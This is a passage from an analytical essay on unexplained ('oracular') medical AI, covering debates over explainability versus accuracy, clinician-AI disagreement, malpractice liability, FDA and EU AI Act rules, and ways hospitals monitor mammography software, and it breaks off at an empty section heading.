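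Holm defends the Explanation View against the objection that after-the-fact explanations simplify a model and so must misrepresent it. Science often relies on useful simplifications. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores the size of molecules but still explains why a sealed can may burst in a fire. That seems right, but physicists also know when the law stops working. Holm accepts that explanations of AI would have to meet a similar standard, and a heat map that looks the same for a husky and a flute does not meet it.

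Holm's final position is more modest than the Explanation View. He allows that validation may be enough for some medical decisions, but argues that decisions shared with a patient require more. He adds that no output is enough to decide on a treatment, because the right treatment also depends on what the patient values. His example is Hannah, who might reject a treatment because it would stop her doing something she cares about. But an explanation of the software wouldn't tell the doctor what Hannah cares about either, so the doctor would still have to ask her. The example shows that a good decision requires more than validation, but it doesn't show that an explanation is what's missing.

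### How a less accurate system could do more good

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply to London that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice. Algorithm aversion may be stronger when software seems opaque, so doctors might reject more of its good advice. A system doctors can understand could then help more patients, even if it is less accurate.

Some simple arithmetic shows when this would happen. Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question and is right in a share *c* of cases, while the system is right in a share *s*. When they disagree, she follows the system in a share *k* of cases, and she is equally likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. Then

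final accuracy = c + k × (s − c)

Suppose a doctor is right 85% of the time. If an opaque system is right 95% of the time and she follows it in 40% of their disagreements, she will be right 89% of the time. If a readable system is right only 92% of the time but she follows it in 80% of their disagreements, she will be right 90.6% of the time. With these accuracies, the readable system helps her more whenever she follows it at least one and a half times as often as the opaque one.

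There is little evidence that doctors behave like this. Hatherley and his co-authors quote Yeomans and colleagues, who concluded that algorithms "also need to be understood", but that research was about software that recommends jokes. In the skin study, written reasons did make people follow the AI more often, but those reasons didn't reflect how the AI had reached its advice. A hospital that only wanted doctors to follow advice more often could add persuasive text to its black box and keep the extra accuracy. The case for a readable model therefore depends on whether it helps doctors decide when to follow its advice.

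For some tasks, accuracy may also matter less than London assumes. In a study by Cai and colleagues, some clinicians wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of a tissue image, since a pathologist would examine them anyway. One said the software "doesn't have to be very accurate". Hatherley and his co-authors suggest that such users may care more about why the software chose an area. This argument applies better to polyp detectors than to five-year cancer forecasts, because an endoscopist can check each area the detector marks.

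Both sides judge medical AI by its effect on patients' health. London would accept a simpler model if its benefits outweighed its errors, and Hatherley and colleagues accept that black boxes could bring large benefits. For a particular task, a trial that randomly assigned clinics to a readable or an opaque system could settle which is better for patients.

### Arguing with the advice

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that transparency is valuable because it lets doctors argue with a system's advice and learn from it. In their main example, a doctor plans to give treatment X, but a transparent system recommends Y, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She investigates and learns that people of that ethnicity are more often genetically prone to a disease she had overlooked, so she switches to Y. If she had obeyed a black box, the patient would have received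 the same treatment, but the doctor would have learned nothing that could help future patients.

Researchers can learn from explanations too. Lim and his co-authors describe an AI model that predicted which cardiac arrest patients would survive on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. The model turned out to rely partly on creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and this discovery led to a new score for deciding whom to put on the machine.

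With a black box, the doctor in the example must either stay with treatment X, knowing it is probably worse, or set aside her own judgement and switch to Y without knowing what was wrong with that judgement. Lim and his co-authors say that she may lose some integrity by switching. They draw on the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that people become alienated from their actions when they have to act against their convictions.

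The appeal to integrity seems weaker than the appeal to learning. Suppose the doctor hears that a specialist with an excellent record favours treatment Y, but the specialist is in surgery and can't explain why. The doctor may sensibly change her mind about which treatment is best. If she does, she is still acting on her own judgement, which now takes the specialist's record into account. She may feel uneasy, but doctors have to rely on other people's expertise all the time.

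An explanation can also be useless. In a case that Lim and his co-authors take from Muralidharan and colleagues, a system recommends end-of-life care over chemotherapy for a man called Hal, and the explanation is that Hal likes badminton. Hal and his doctor can't tell whether badminton is a sign of something relevant to his health or the training data were skewed. Lim and his co-authors answer that designers should make the relevance of each factor clear and that doctors need training in how to use explanations.

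They also consider giving the doctor a second program that writes good reasons for the advice, whether or not those reasons produced it. They compare this to a doctor who hires a brilliant speaker to defend all her decisions. Her patients would learn little from the defence, because the speaker could have defended the opposite decision just as well.

Lim and colleagues treat transparency as one benefit to weigh against others, including accuracy, and they accept an explanation only if it closely matches how the model works. Experiments have found little evidence that explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. But those experiments mostly measured decisions on the cases at hand, so they would have missed anything clinicians learned from explanations that could help with later patients.

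### Human experts who can't explain themselves

Doctors can't fully explain their own judgements either. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to deteriorate without being able to say why. People also get their own reasons wrong and make up plausible ones afterwards, as Zerilli and colleagues point out in a passage that Hatherley and his co-authors quote. If hospitals act on the unexplained hunches of their staff, it seems inconsistent not to trust software with a better record.

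In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London gives another reason to distrust the preference for human judgement. He writes that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to make diagnoses and predictions, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

Some AI systems now give more reasons for their advice than doctors do. In *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, Zohny describes AMIE, a Google language model that writes care plans with step-by-step reasoning and references to clinical guidelines. In a test with simulated patients, reviewers who didn't know who had written each plan judged that 89% to 93% of AMIE's treatment recommendations followed guidelines, compared with 75% to 81% for primary care physicians. Zohny warns that AMIE's written reasoning may not be what produced its advice. He gives more weight to the references,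 because a doctor can look them up.

His point depends on the difference between explaining a judgement and justifying it. An explanation describes how someone reached the judgement, while a justification gives reasons to think it is a good one. A radiologist may be unable to explain how she spotted a tumour, but she can write "spiky mass, upper left" in her recall note, and a colleague can look at the same spot. A score of 92 comes with neither an explanation nor a justification.

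Nobody asks a radiologist to show every step of her thinking, so the comparison with human experts is a good reply to people who demand that of a model, but a poor one to people who want reasons they can check. A radiologist can usually give such reasons, and she can also reconsider when a colleague mentions that the patient had an earlier operation.

### What patients need to know

Bjerring and Busch argue that unexplained advice puts two of a doctor's duties in conflict. If a system is more accurate and better informed than any human expert, a doctor has a duty to follow it, other things being equal, just as a general practitioner should accept a specialist's reading of a scan. But she also has a duty to make decisions together with her patient, which requires both of them to understand the reasons for each option, and they can't do that when the system is a black box.

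One example is a patient called Mary. A network that uses hundreds of facts about each patient estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. Mary asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can only say that the system is very accurate. In a second version, Mary has the cancer, and the system ranks removing both breasts far above hormone treatment, which she would prefer. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option but can't tell her why hormone treatment ranked so low.

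Blackman and Veerapen answer that doctors and patients already act without full explanations. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients have at least one symptom for which they get no biomedical explanation. Doctors diagnose some illnesses by ruling out everything else, and about half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion, without direct evidence. Patients still consent to treatment in all these cases, and few people think their consent is invalid.

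These comparisons answer only part of Mary's question. When nobody knows what causes a man's illness, his doctor can still tell him why she thinks he has it. If she diagnosed it by exclusion, she can list the tests that ruled out other illnesses. But Mary's doctor can't give her the grounds for the conclusion. Guidelines based on expert opinion are closer to Mary's case, although a doctor can often read the panel's arguments and disagree with them.

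Blackman and Veerapen have a better argument, which is a dilemma. If a doctor has other knowledge about the case, she can use it to explain her recommendation, whatever the software contributed. If she has none, she couldn't judge the software's explanation anyway and would have to rely on its track record. But this leaves out a middle case, since a doctor may be unable to reach a conclusion alone and still be able to check a reason once someone points it out, as a radiologist can check whether calcium specks branch.

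An explanation may be most useful to Mary because it could change her options. Suppose the hormone treatment scored badly because of another drug she takes. If she could stop taking that drug, the ranking might change. But if the low score came from something she can't change, such as the type of tumour, a well-tested estimate of her chances with each treatment would give her most of what she needs to choose. Bjerring and Busch acknowledge that their examples are extreme and that many systems will be less opaque.

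Mary's doctor also has to decide whether to mention the software at all. Many ethicists think she must. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, disagrees and replies to four arguments for a duty to tell patients:

| Argument for telling patients | Hatherley's reply |
|---|---|
| The software carries risks, such as bias against some ethnic groups | Hospitals should reduce serious risks before using it, and asking patients to accept them shifts the responsibility |
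| Patients have a right to refuse AI because of reasonable worries about its effect on society | The same right would let them refuse many other ordinary practices |
| Many patients would change their decision if they knew | Patients' preferences can't settle what doctors must reveal, since in a homophobic society they might want to know a doctor's sexuality |
| Unexplained advice weakens shared decisions | Telling patients about the software doesn't explain its advice |

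He also worries that disclosure could leave patients worse off, because a hospital that had told them about a badly tested system might claim that it had done its duty.

Hatherley borrows a comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen. Doctors don't list every influence on their advice, such as half-remembered lectures or the last 30 patients they treated. The comparison works well when the software is a minor influence. If the score is the main reason for removing both of Mary's breasts, it is more like a specialist's report, which a doctor would normally mention. Hatherley would say that the software then has too large a role. But if the software is more accurate than any doctor, London's argument supports giving it that role.

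Likewise, the reply about shared decisions shows only that disclosure is not enough. Mary might want a second opinion if she knew that her doctor couldn't explain a recommendation. Even a doctor with no duty to bring up the software can't honestly answer Mary's question about her risk without mentioning it.

### What clinicians owe when they and the system disagree

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) discuss a 75-year-old man who comes to an emergency department short of breath. A scan shows a small blood clot in his lung. Clots in the lung can kill, but the smallest don't always need treatment. Blood thinners are risky for him because he has had bleeding in his gut. An imaginary AI system called PE-TER, about as good as human clinicians at this task, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. His doctor, Dr Parker, would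 rather give no drugs and watch him closely.

They examine three rules for such cases and find fault with each. One is to defer to the system. Bjerring and Busch's duty to follow the better expert supports this rule, as does, to some extent, the arithmetic of overruling an accurate adviser. But if Dr Parker deferred, she would ignore that the patient looks stable and that he has told her he is afraid of blood thinners because of a bad experience.

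Many official guidelines also require that a clinician be able to overrule the software, but they rarely specify when she should. Pozzi and her co-authors give a warning from outside medicine. In 2015, the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England crashed and seriously injured five people after a human overruled its computerised safety system.

Kempt and Nagel propose the last rule, which is that a second doctor decides whenever the first disagrees with the system. The two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with the software. But a patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and the second doctor might recommend a third treatment.

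Pozzi and her co-authors would have Dr Parker find out first what the disagreement is about. Their discussion suggests three possibilities:

| Source of the disagreement | In this case | A sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | PE-TER has the scan but doesn't know how well the patient looks | Check what information the system used and do more tests if there is time |
| Different weight given to the same evidence | Both take the old bleeding into account, but Dr Parker thinks it more serious | Reconsider the risks and perhaps change the dose or length of treatment |
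| Different values | PE-TER tries to prevent another clot, while the patient is more afraid of bleeding | Ask the patient which risk he would rather take |

They suggest that Dr Parker might settle on a short course of blood thinners. That could be a good choice, but a compromise isn't safer just because it lies between two recommendations. The short course might expose the man to bleeding and still leave him poorly protected against clots. Dr Parker needs a medical reason to choose it, such as trial results in similar patients.

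An oracular system also makes it harder to find the source of a disagreement. PE-TER gives no reasons, so Dr Parker can't tell how much weight it gave to the patient's earlier bleeding. She can still find out what information it receives and what its designers built it to prevent, because these are general facts about the software. If it never receives notes about earlier bleeding, she has a good reason to discount its advice for this patient. If it does receive them, she knows much less about why they disagree.

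Whatever she decides, she has duties to the patient that a simple rule for choosing between her judgment and PE-TER's would leave out. Her diagnosis and PE-TER's both indicate a clot, so she has to tell him about it even if she gives him no drugs, and she has to keep watching him in case she is wrong. Pozzi and her co-authors reject any standard procedure for all disagreements. Their position is convincing for emergencies with several possible treatments, but less so for breast screening, where the question is always whether to recall the woman and there is time for arbitration.

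Pozzi and colleagues also warn doctors against relaxing when the system agrees with them, because if both are wrong, the agreement makes the doctor more confident in the wrong answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this false confirmation. Kempt and Nagel's rule would not catch it, because a second doctor reviews the case only when the first disagrees with the software.

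## Who is responsible and what the law requires

If Dr Parker gives the blood thinners and the man bleeds, or withholds them and the clot harms him, he may sue her, the hospital or the company behind PE-TER. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainability matters* that a doctor who can't tell when an unexplained system is wrong is legally safer agreeing with it every time. They see this as a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors make choices to avoid lawsuits rather than to meet patients' needs.

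### The Oracle and the AI Colleague

Wei and colleagues compare two imaginary extremes. Their "Oracle" gives conclusions with no explanation, while their "AI Colleague" justifies its conclusions as precisely as a doctor would. The Oracle doesn't have to be accurate, so the term is broader than Cabitza's. A doctor who receives the Oracle's advice faces four possible outcomes:

| | The Oracle is right | The Oracle is wrong |
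|---|---|---|
| Doctor agrees | No liability | Doctor and manufacturer share liability, or the manufacturer bears it all |
| Doctor disagrees | Doctor fully liable | No liability |

Let *L* be the cost to the doctor of full liability, *s* the share of that cost she bears after following wrong advice, and *p* the chance that the Oracle is right. Then

expected cost of agreeing = (1 − p) × s × L

expected cost of disagreeing = p × L

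and agreeing is cheaper whenever p is greater than s / (1 + s). If she bears the whole cost of following wrong advice, the Oracle only has to be right more than half the time. If she bears half the cost, it has to be right more than a third of the time. An oracular system in Cabitza's sense is far above both thresholds. With one that is right 95% of the time, disagreeing costs her at least 19 times as much as agreeing.

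With the AI Colleague, the doctor alone is liable for a wrong decision, because the explanation gave her the means to judge the advice. She can no longer share the blame by agreeing, so she has a reason to check. Wei and colleagues calculate when checking pays, using a score *k* for her diligence and a score *E* for the quality of the explanation, both with a maximum of 1:

share of wrong advice she catches = k × p × E

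share of right advice she rejects = (1 − k) × (1 − p × E)

If the explanations are perfect, checking lowers her expected liability once her diligence is above 0.5, whatever the system's accuracy.

That result depends on very optimistic formulas. For a system that is right 95% of the time, they imply that a doctor with a diligence of 0.5 catches 47.5% of the wrong answers and rejects only 2.5% of the right ones. She is 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, which is just enough to break even. Wei and colleagues assume that explanations give her this ability, but experiments have found little sign of it. The result is also sensitive to the quality of the explanations. If that quality falls from 1 to 0.9, the diligence she needs rises to 0.76, and if it falls to 0.5, she needs a diligence of 0.95.

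The model also gives manufacturers a reason to add explanations, since doing so moves liability to the doctor. Wei and colleagues would make an exception for an explanation that doesn't match how the system reached its conclusion. If such an explanation misled a careful doctor, the manufacturer could be solely liable. But a patient or doctor would first have to prove the mismatch, which is hard with a neural network.

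### How malpractice law differs from the model

A doctor's liability in malpractice law depends mainly on whether she was careful, whereas in the Oracle table it depends on whether she was right. In both the United States and Germany, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026).

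A careful doctor can therefore overrule correct advice without being negligent. If Dr Parker knew that PE-TER had never received notes about earlier bleeding, she would have a good defence for overruling it, even if its advice turned out to be right. A doctor who follows wrong advice can also be negligent if a competent colleague would have noticed the error. Wei and colleagues accept this when the advice is obviously wrong, but otherwise they expect the system's agreement to count in the doctor's favour.

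Doctors don't seem to feel so protected. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) reports interviews with ten physicians. All ten worried about colleagues relying on AI uncritically, which could itself be grounds for a malpractice claim. One said of prescribing, "it's still 100% on me". Another worried about the legal effect of having to document whether she accepted or rejected the AI's recommendation.

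Shifting the blame to the manufacturer is also difficult. Product liability doesn't require negligence, but the product has to be defective. In the EU, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and lawyers could dispute whether software that misses a tumour is unsafe or just performs poorly. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases across 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016. They expect many patients to sue the doctor or hospital instead, because that is simpler.

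Another weakness of the model is that it uses the same *p* for every case, although a doctor often knows more about some cases than others. If she is 99% reliable in a case and the system is 95% reliable, she would be legally safer overruling it, unless she would bear less than about a fifth of full liability for following wrong advice.

The model also treats all errors alike, but a missed cancer is much more likely to lead to a lawsuit than an unnecessary recall. Even if only one flag in ten is right, recalling every flagged woman is legally safer for the radiologist as long as the expected liability for an unnecessary recall is less than a ninth of that for a missed cancer. Radiologists therefore face legal pressure to accept flags in screening, and much of the resulting harm falls on healthy women who are recalled unnecessarily.

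Even after these corrections, doctors still have an incentive to agree with the system in some cases. When the system is very accurate, agreeing is usually good for the patient too. The doctor's legal interest conflicts more with the patient's interest when the black box is mediocre. In the model, a doctor who is right 85% of the time would be legally safer agreeing with a system that is right only 60% of the time.

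### What mock jurors decided

In a 2025 experiment, mock jurors read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when AI had flagged the bleed, compared with half when the AI had missed it too, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, said radiologists may face an "AI penalty" when software finds something they missed.

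These figures can replace the model's invented ones. If the damages awarded are the same, the radiologist's expected damages for following a wrong all-clear are 50/73, or 68%, of those for overruling a correct flag. The threshold is then about 41%, so agreeing is legally safer with any system that is right more often than that. But the model's more extreme case, in which agreement removes the doctor's liability, looks unrealistic, since half the jurors still blamed a radiologist whose AI had agreed with her.

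When the researchers also told jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third in the case where both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed. A radiologist can produce such figures in court even if nobody can explain why the AI gave a particular answer. If she can show that most of a product's flags are false alarms, jurors may more easily understand why she dismissed one.

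A radiologist's legal risk also depends on when she reads the scan. In March 2026, researchers from Penn State, Brown and Seton Hall published a follow-up study with 282 participants. The AI had again correctly flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. In one version she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other she read it both before and after. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient when she had read it only once, a gap of 22 percentage points. Reading the scan first also keeps the radiologist from simply copying the software, so the legally safer routine is probably medically better too.

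In a study of treatment advice, Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose patient had ovarian cancer and came to harm after chemotherapy. The physicians' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries consist of lay people. Each participant read one of four versions of the case and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

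| Doctor's decision | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group rated the same dose as more reasonable when the AI had advised it. The gap was about 0.4 points for Americans at either dose, but it was not significant for German physicians judging the standard dose or for the German public judging the nonstandard one. So the AI's support helps a doctor somewhat, as Wei and colleagues predict. But every average was above the midpoint of 4, even when the doctor had rejected the AI's advice. This doesn't fit a model in which disagreeing with a correct system always brings full liability.

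These experiments didn't compare explained with unexplained advice, so they don't isolate the effect of leaving out an explanation. Judging a short written case is also very different from sitting through a trial.

### The American exemption for decision software

Malpractice law applies after a patient has come to harm. Device law applies earlier, when a company wants to sell its software, and in the United States explanations affect which software the FDA regulates. In 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts, Congress exempted some decision software from the legal definition of a medical device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four conditions, and software has to meet all of them:

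1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

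Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition because it analyses an image. The guidance specifically includes software that highlights abnormalities in an image and assesses how severe the disease is. Adding explanations, however good, wouldn't exempt it from regulation, because meeting the other three conditions doesn't make up for failing the first. The same applies to ECG models and to Clairity Breast's five-year forecasts.

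For software that uses only records, the fourth condition determines whether it counts as a device. One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a woman's medical record, including the radiologist's report on her latest mammogram, and lists options for follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reports a summary of its performance. The FDA still counts it as a device because the doctor can't tell which facts from the record it used or which of them most influenced the recommendation. The doctor also lacks details about the training and test data, such as the women's breast density and ethnicity, and so can't judge whether the results apply to her patients.

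Much of what the FDA wants developers to disclose is general information about the software, such as its purpose, inputs, development and performance in studies, which doesn't explain a particular answer. But the FDA also recommends giving relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data, and in the mammogram example it counts the absence of the "key variables" against the software. An oracular system with thorough general documentation would therefore meet part of the condition but probably still fail it.

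The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software twice in January 2026. The 6 January version replaced the 2022 guidance, whose critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that some of its restrictions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. The current version, issued on 29 January, made a minor correction.

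The FDA still says that software giving a specific diagnosis or treatment directive fails the third condition. But it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its examples include a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. Such a program must still let the doctor review the basis for its prediction.

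The other change is that the FDA now deals with urgent decisions under the fourth condition instead of the third. It reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias is worse under time pressure. A sepsis alarm therefore counts as a device even if it gives faithful reasons.

Software that fails the conditions is a medical device. Companies can still sell it legally, but for many devices they first need clearance or approval from the FDA.

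### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. That includes the vast majority of AI medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. A table from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), leaves out devices that hospitals make for their own use.

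Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limits, but they must describe its ability to provide information that explains its output only "where applicable".

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). A radiologist can do all of this and still be unable to tell whether a particular score of 92 is wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue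 that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. A product already on the market by then can stay there without meeting them, and the company can keep selling new units as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A mammogram reader launched in 2027 could therefore reach new hospitals in 2029 without having to comply with Articles 13 and 14.

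By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of these duties to limit where device law already gives equal or better protection. It may limit those in Articles 13 and 14, among others, but the changes must not reduce the overall level of protection.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers only systems on a separate list, Annex III. An ordinary mammogram reader is not on that list, so Mary, whose doctor couldn't say why her risk was 92%, would have no right to an explanation under this article. Emergency triage software is the likely medical exception. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* notes that such software may also count as a medical device.

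Even where Article 86 applies, the hospital has to explain only the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It could perhaps do so by telling the patient that the software gave her a high score and that the doctor relied on it, even if no one knows why the score was high. Article 86 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027, so the article may have little effect before then. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) says that neither the AI Act nor the EU's data protection law specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice.

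### Whether any rule bans unexplained advice

Neither the American exemption nor the AI Act expressly bans an accurate system for giving no reasons. In the United States, software that gives no reasons can fall under FDA regulation, but the FDA can still allow its sale.

Article 13 of the AI Act comes closest to banning oracular systems, but how close depends on what it means to "interpret" an output. Suppose the instructions for a mammogram reader state that 30% of women with a score above 90 have cancer. A radiologist can then interpret a score of 92 as a 30% chance of cancer, and use it appropriately by looking at the mammogram again. On this reading, an oracular system complies if its maker has tested it well and described the results clearly. A stricter reading would require some indication of why this woman's score was high. The words "where applicable" in the article support the first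 reading, because they suggest the drafters expected some high-risk systems to be unable to explain their output. Courts have had little chance to settle the question for medical devices, since the duty doesn't apply to those devices until 2028.

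## Ways to oversee a system that gives no reasons

A hospital can check an oracular system by comparing its answers with outcomes over many patients, both before and during use. This is system-level oversight, and it needs no explanations. For example, the hospital can find out what happened to women with high scores even though it can't find out why the system gave one of them a 92. But system-level oversight can't show a radiologist whether the score in front of her is wrong. For that she needs case-level oversight, and researchers have tried several designs that give her something other than reasons to judge the score by.

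### Silent tests on local patients

A hospital can run software silently before letting it influence anyone's care. In breast screening, the software reads every new mammogram, but the radiologists making the decisions don't see its results. South Birmingham's breast screening service tested Mia this way for eight months, according to an abstract in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). The human readers recalled 416 women in that time, 78 of whom had cancer. The team reviewed the cases in which Mia and the readers disagreed.

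A silent test can reveal that the software flags far too many women, fails on certain images or misses cancers that the readers find. It can't show how radiologists will react to the flags. It is also slow to reveal cancers that the readers missed, because a woman flagged only by the software receives a normal result. Reviewing the disagreements takes the most staff time.

### Thresholds for different machines

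Hospitals also have to choose the score above which the system flags a scan, and a threshold that suits one X-ray machine may not suit another. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, a commercial mammogram reader that gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three kinds of machine. They found that the best single threshold was 23, then looked for the best threshold for each machine.

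| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score of cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Sensitivity of two radiologists | 83.8% | 95.2% | 94.3% |

A score of 28 might reassure a radiologist who is used to images from the Siemens machine, but half the cancers on the Philips machine scored 28 or less. The software's maker told the researchers it had trained the software mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference.

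With a separate threshold for each machine, the software flagged 12.7% of mammograms instead of 18.6% and caught two more of the cancers that radiologists had found. But it still missed eight of the 33 cancers on the Philips machine. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may be unsuitable for AI altogether. Their figures are rough, because each machine's mammograms included only 21 to 74 cancers and the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms.

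"Best" here means the threshold with the highest Youden index:

Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. In the Swiss data, a point of sensitivity corresponded to 1.3 cancers and a point of specificity to about 225 healthy women, so the index weights one missed cancer the same as roughly 170 false alarms. A screening programme might or might not accept that ratio, but it should choose the ratio itself rather than let a formula set it.

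### The threshold adjustment in London

Google's team took more account of what a clinic can handle. For its study of past mammograms, the company chose a threshold to suit each screening centre's recall rate, using 10,000 cases from that centre. It told the researchers it would do the same before any clinical use, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*.

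Kelly and colleagues found that thresholds from the older data were much too low for new patients at the two London services. The team had decided in advance that the software's recall rate could be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's, and that the predicted number of arbitrations had to stay below 2.5 times the number with two human readers. After about two weeks, the team compared the recall rates and raised the thresholds.

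| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First reader, before the adjustment | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Software, before the adjustment | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, after the adjustment | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Software, after the adjustment | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The adjustment brought service 1 exactly to the limit. Service 2 was still 5.3 points above its first reader, partly because the reader had begun to recall fewer women. The mix of women also changed a lot from week to week, so two weeks of data were an unreliable basis for a new threshold.

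Raising the threshold was a sensible fix because the software could still distinguish women with cancer from women without it. When the team counted only cancers found at screening, the software's AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. If the AUC had fallen, the software might have needed retraining.

The team could also investigate the cause without an explanation from the software. In the older data, the software recalled 10.9% of women X-rayed on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those X-rayed on an older one. A service that tracks the recall rate for each machine can notice such a problem as soon as it installs new equipment. If it tracks only the overall rate, it may see a slow rise with no obvious cause.

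Recall rates are useful early on because they need no follow-up. Service 1 had 1,358 examinations before the adjustment, enough to measure a recall rate of 11.3% to within about 1.7 percentage points. Counting recalls also takes almost no staff time. But the recall rate only shows how many women the software flags, so it would look normal if the software flagged the usual number of women but the wrong ones.

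The NHS computer system requires a reason for every recall, and Google's software doesn't supply one. The NHS would have to change that system before the software could act as a reader.

### Harms that take years to show

A screening service has to count the cancers it finds to learn whether its software misses any, but it finds few each year. A service that screens 20,000 women a year at the English detection rate finds about 180 cancers, and chance alone would usually put the yearly count between 154 and 206. If new software caused the service to miss one in ten cancers it used to find, the count would fall to about 162. That is still within the range expected by chance, so nobody could be sure that anything was wrong.

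It takes even longer to check a particular group of women. The number of cancers needed to measure a sensitivity *s* to within a margin *m* is about

1.96² × s × (1 − s) / m²

Estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 138 cancers if the sensitivity is 90% and 196 if it is 85%. Kelly and colleagues similarly estimate that a subgroup needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. In two months in London, they collected 9,266 usable examinations and found 73 cancers in total. At that pace, a group that makes up 5% of the women would take about four or five years to reach the required number of examinations.

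If every English service used the same software and pooled its data, the same group could have enough examinations within two months. That is a strong argument for national monitoring, although pooling can hide a fault that affects only one type of machine. National monitoring also depends on good records, and Kelly and colleagues found that the services recorded ethnicity inconsistently.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, recommends that programmes continuously track interval cancers as well as recalls and positive predictive value. English services could add the software's score to their existing reviews of interval cancers and sort the missed cases by age, ethnicity, breast density and the machine used, which would take little extra time. This would show where the software and radiologists miss the same cancers, which comparing them with each other can't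 show.

But in England, an interval cancer (one found between screenings) can take three years to appear, and the software may have changed by then. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that during the German study of 463,094 women, which lasted less than two years, the manufacturer updated its product ten times and the AI models inside it three times. An audit may therefore accurately assess a version that no clinic still uses.

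### Confidence scores

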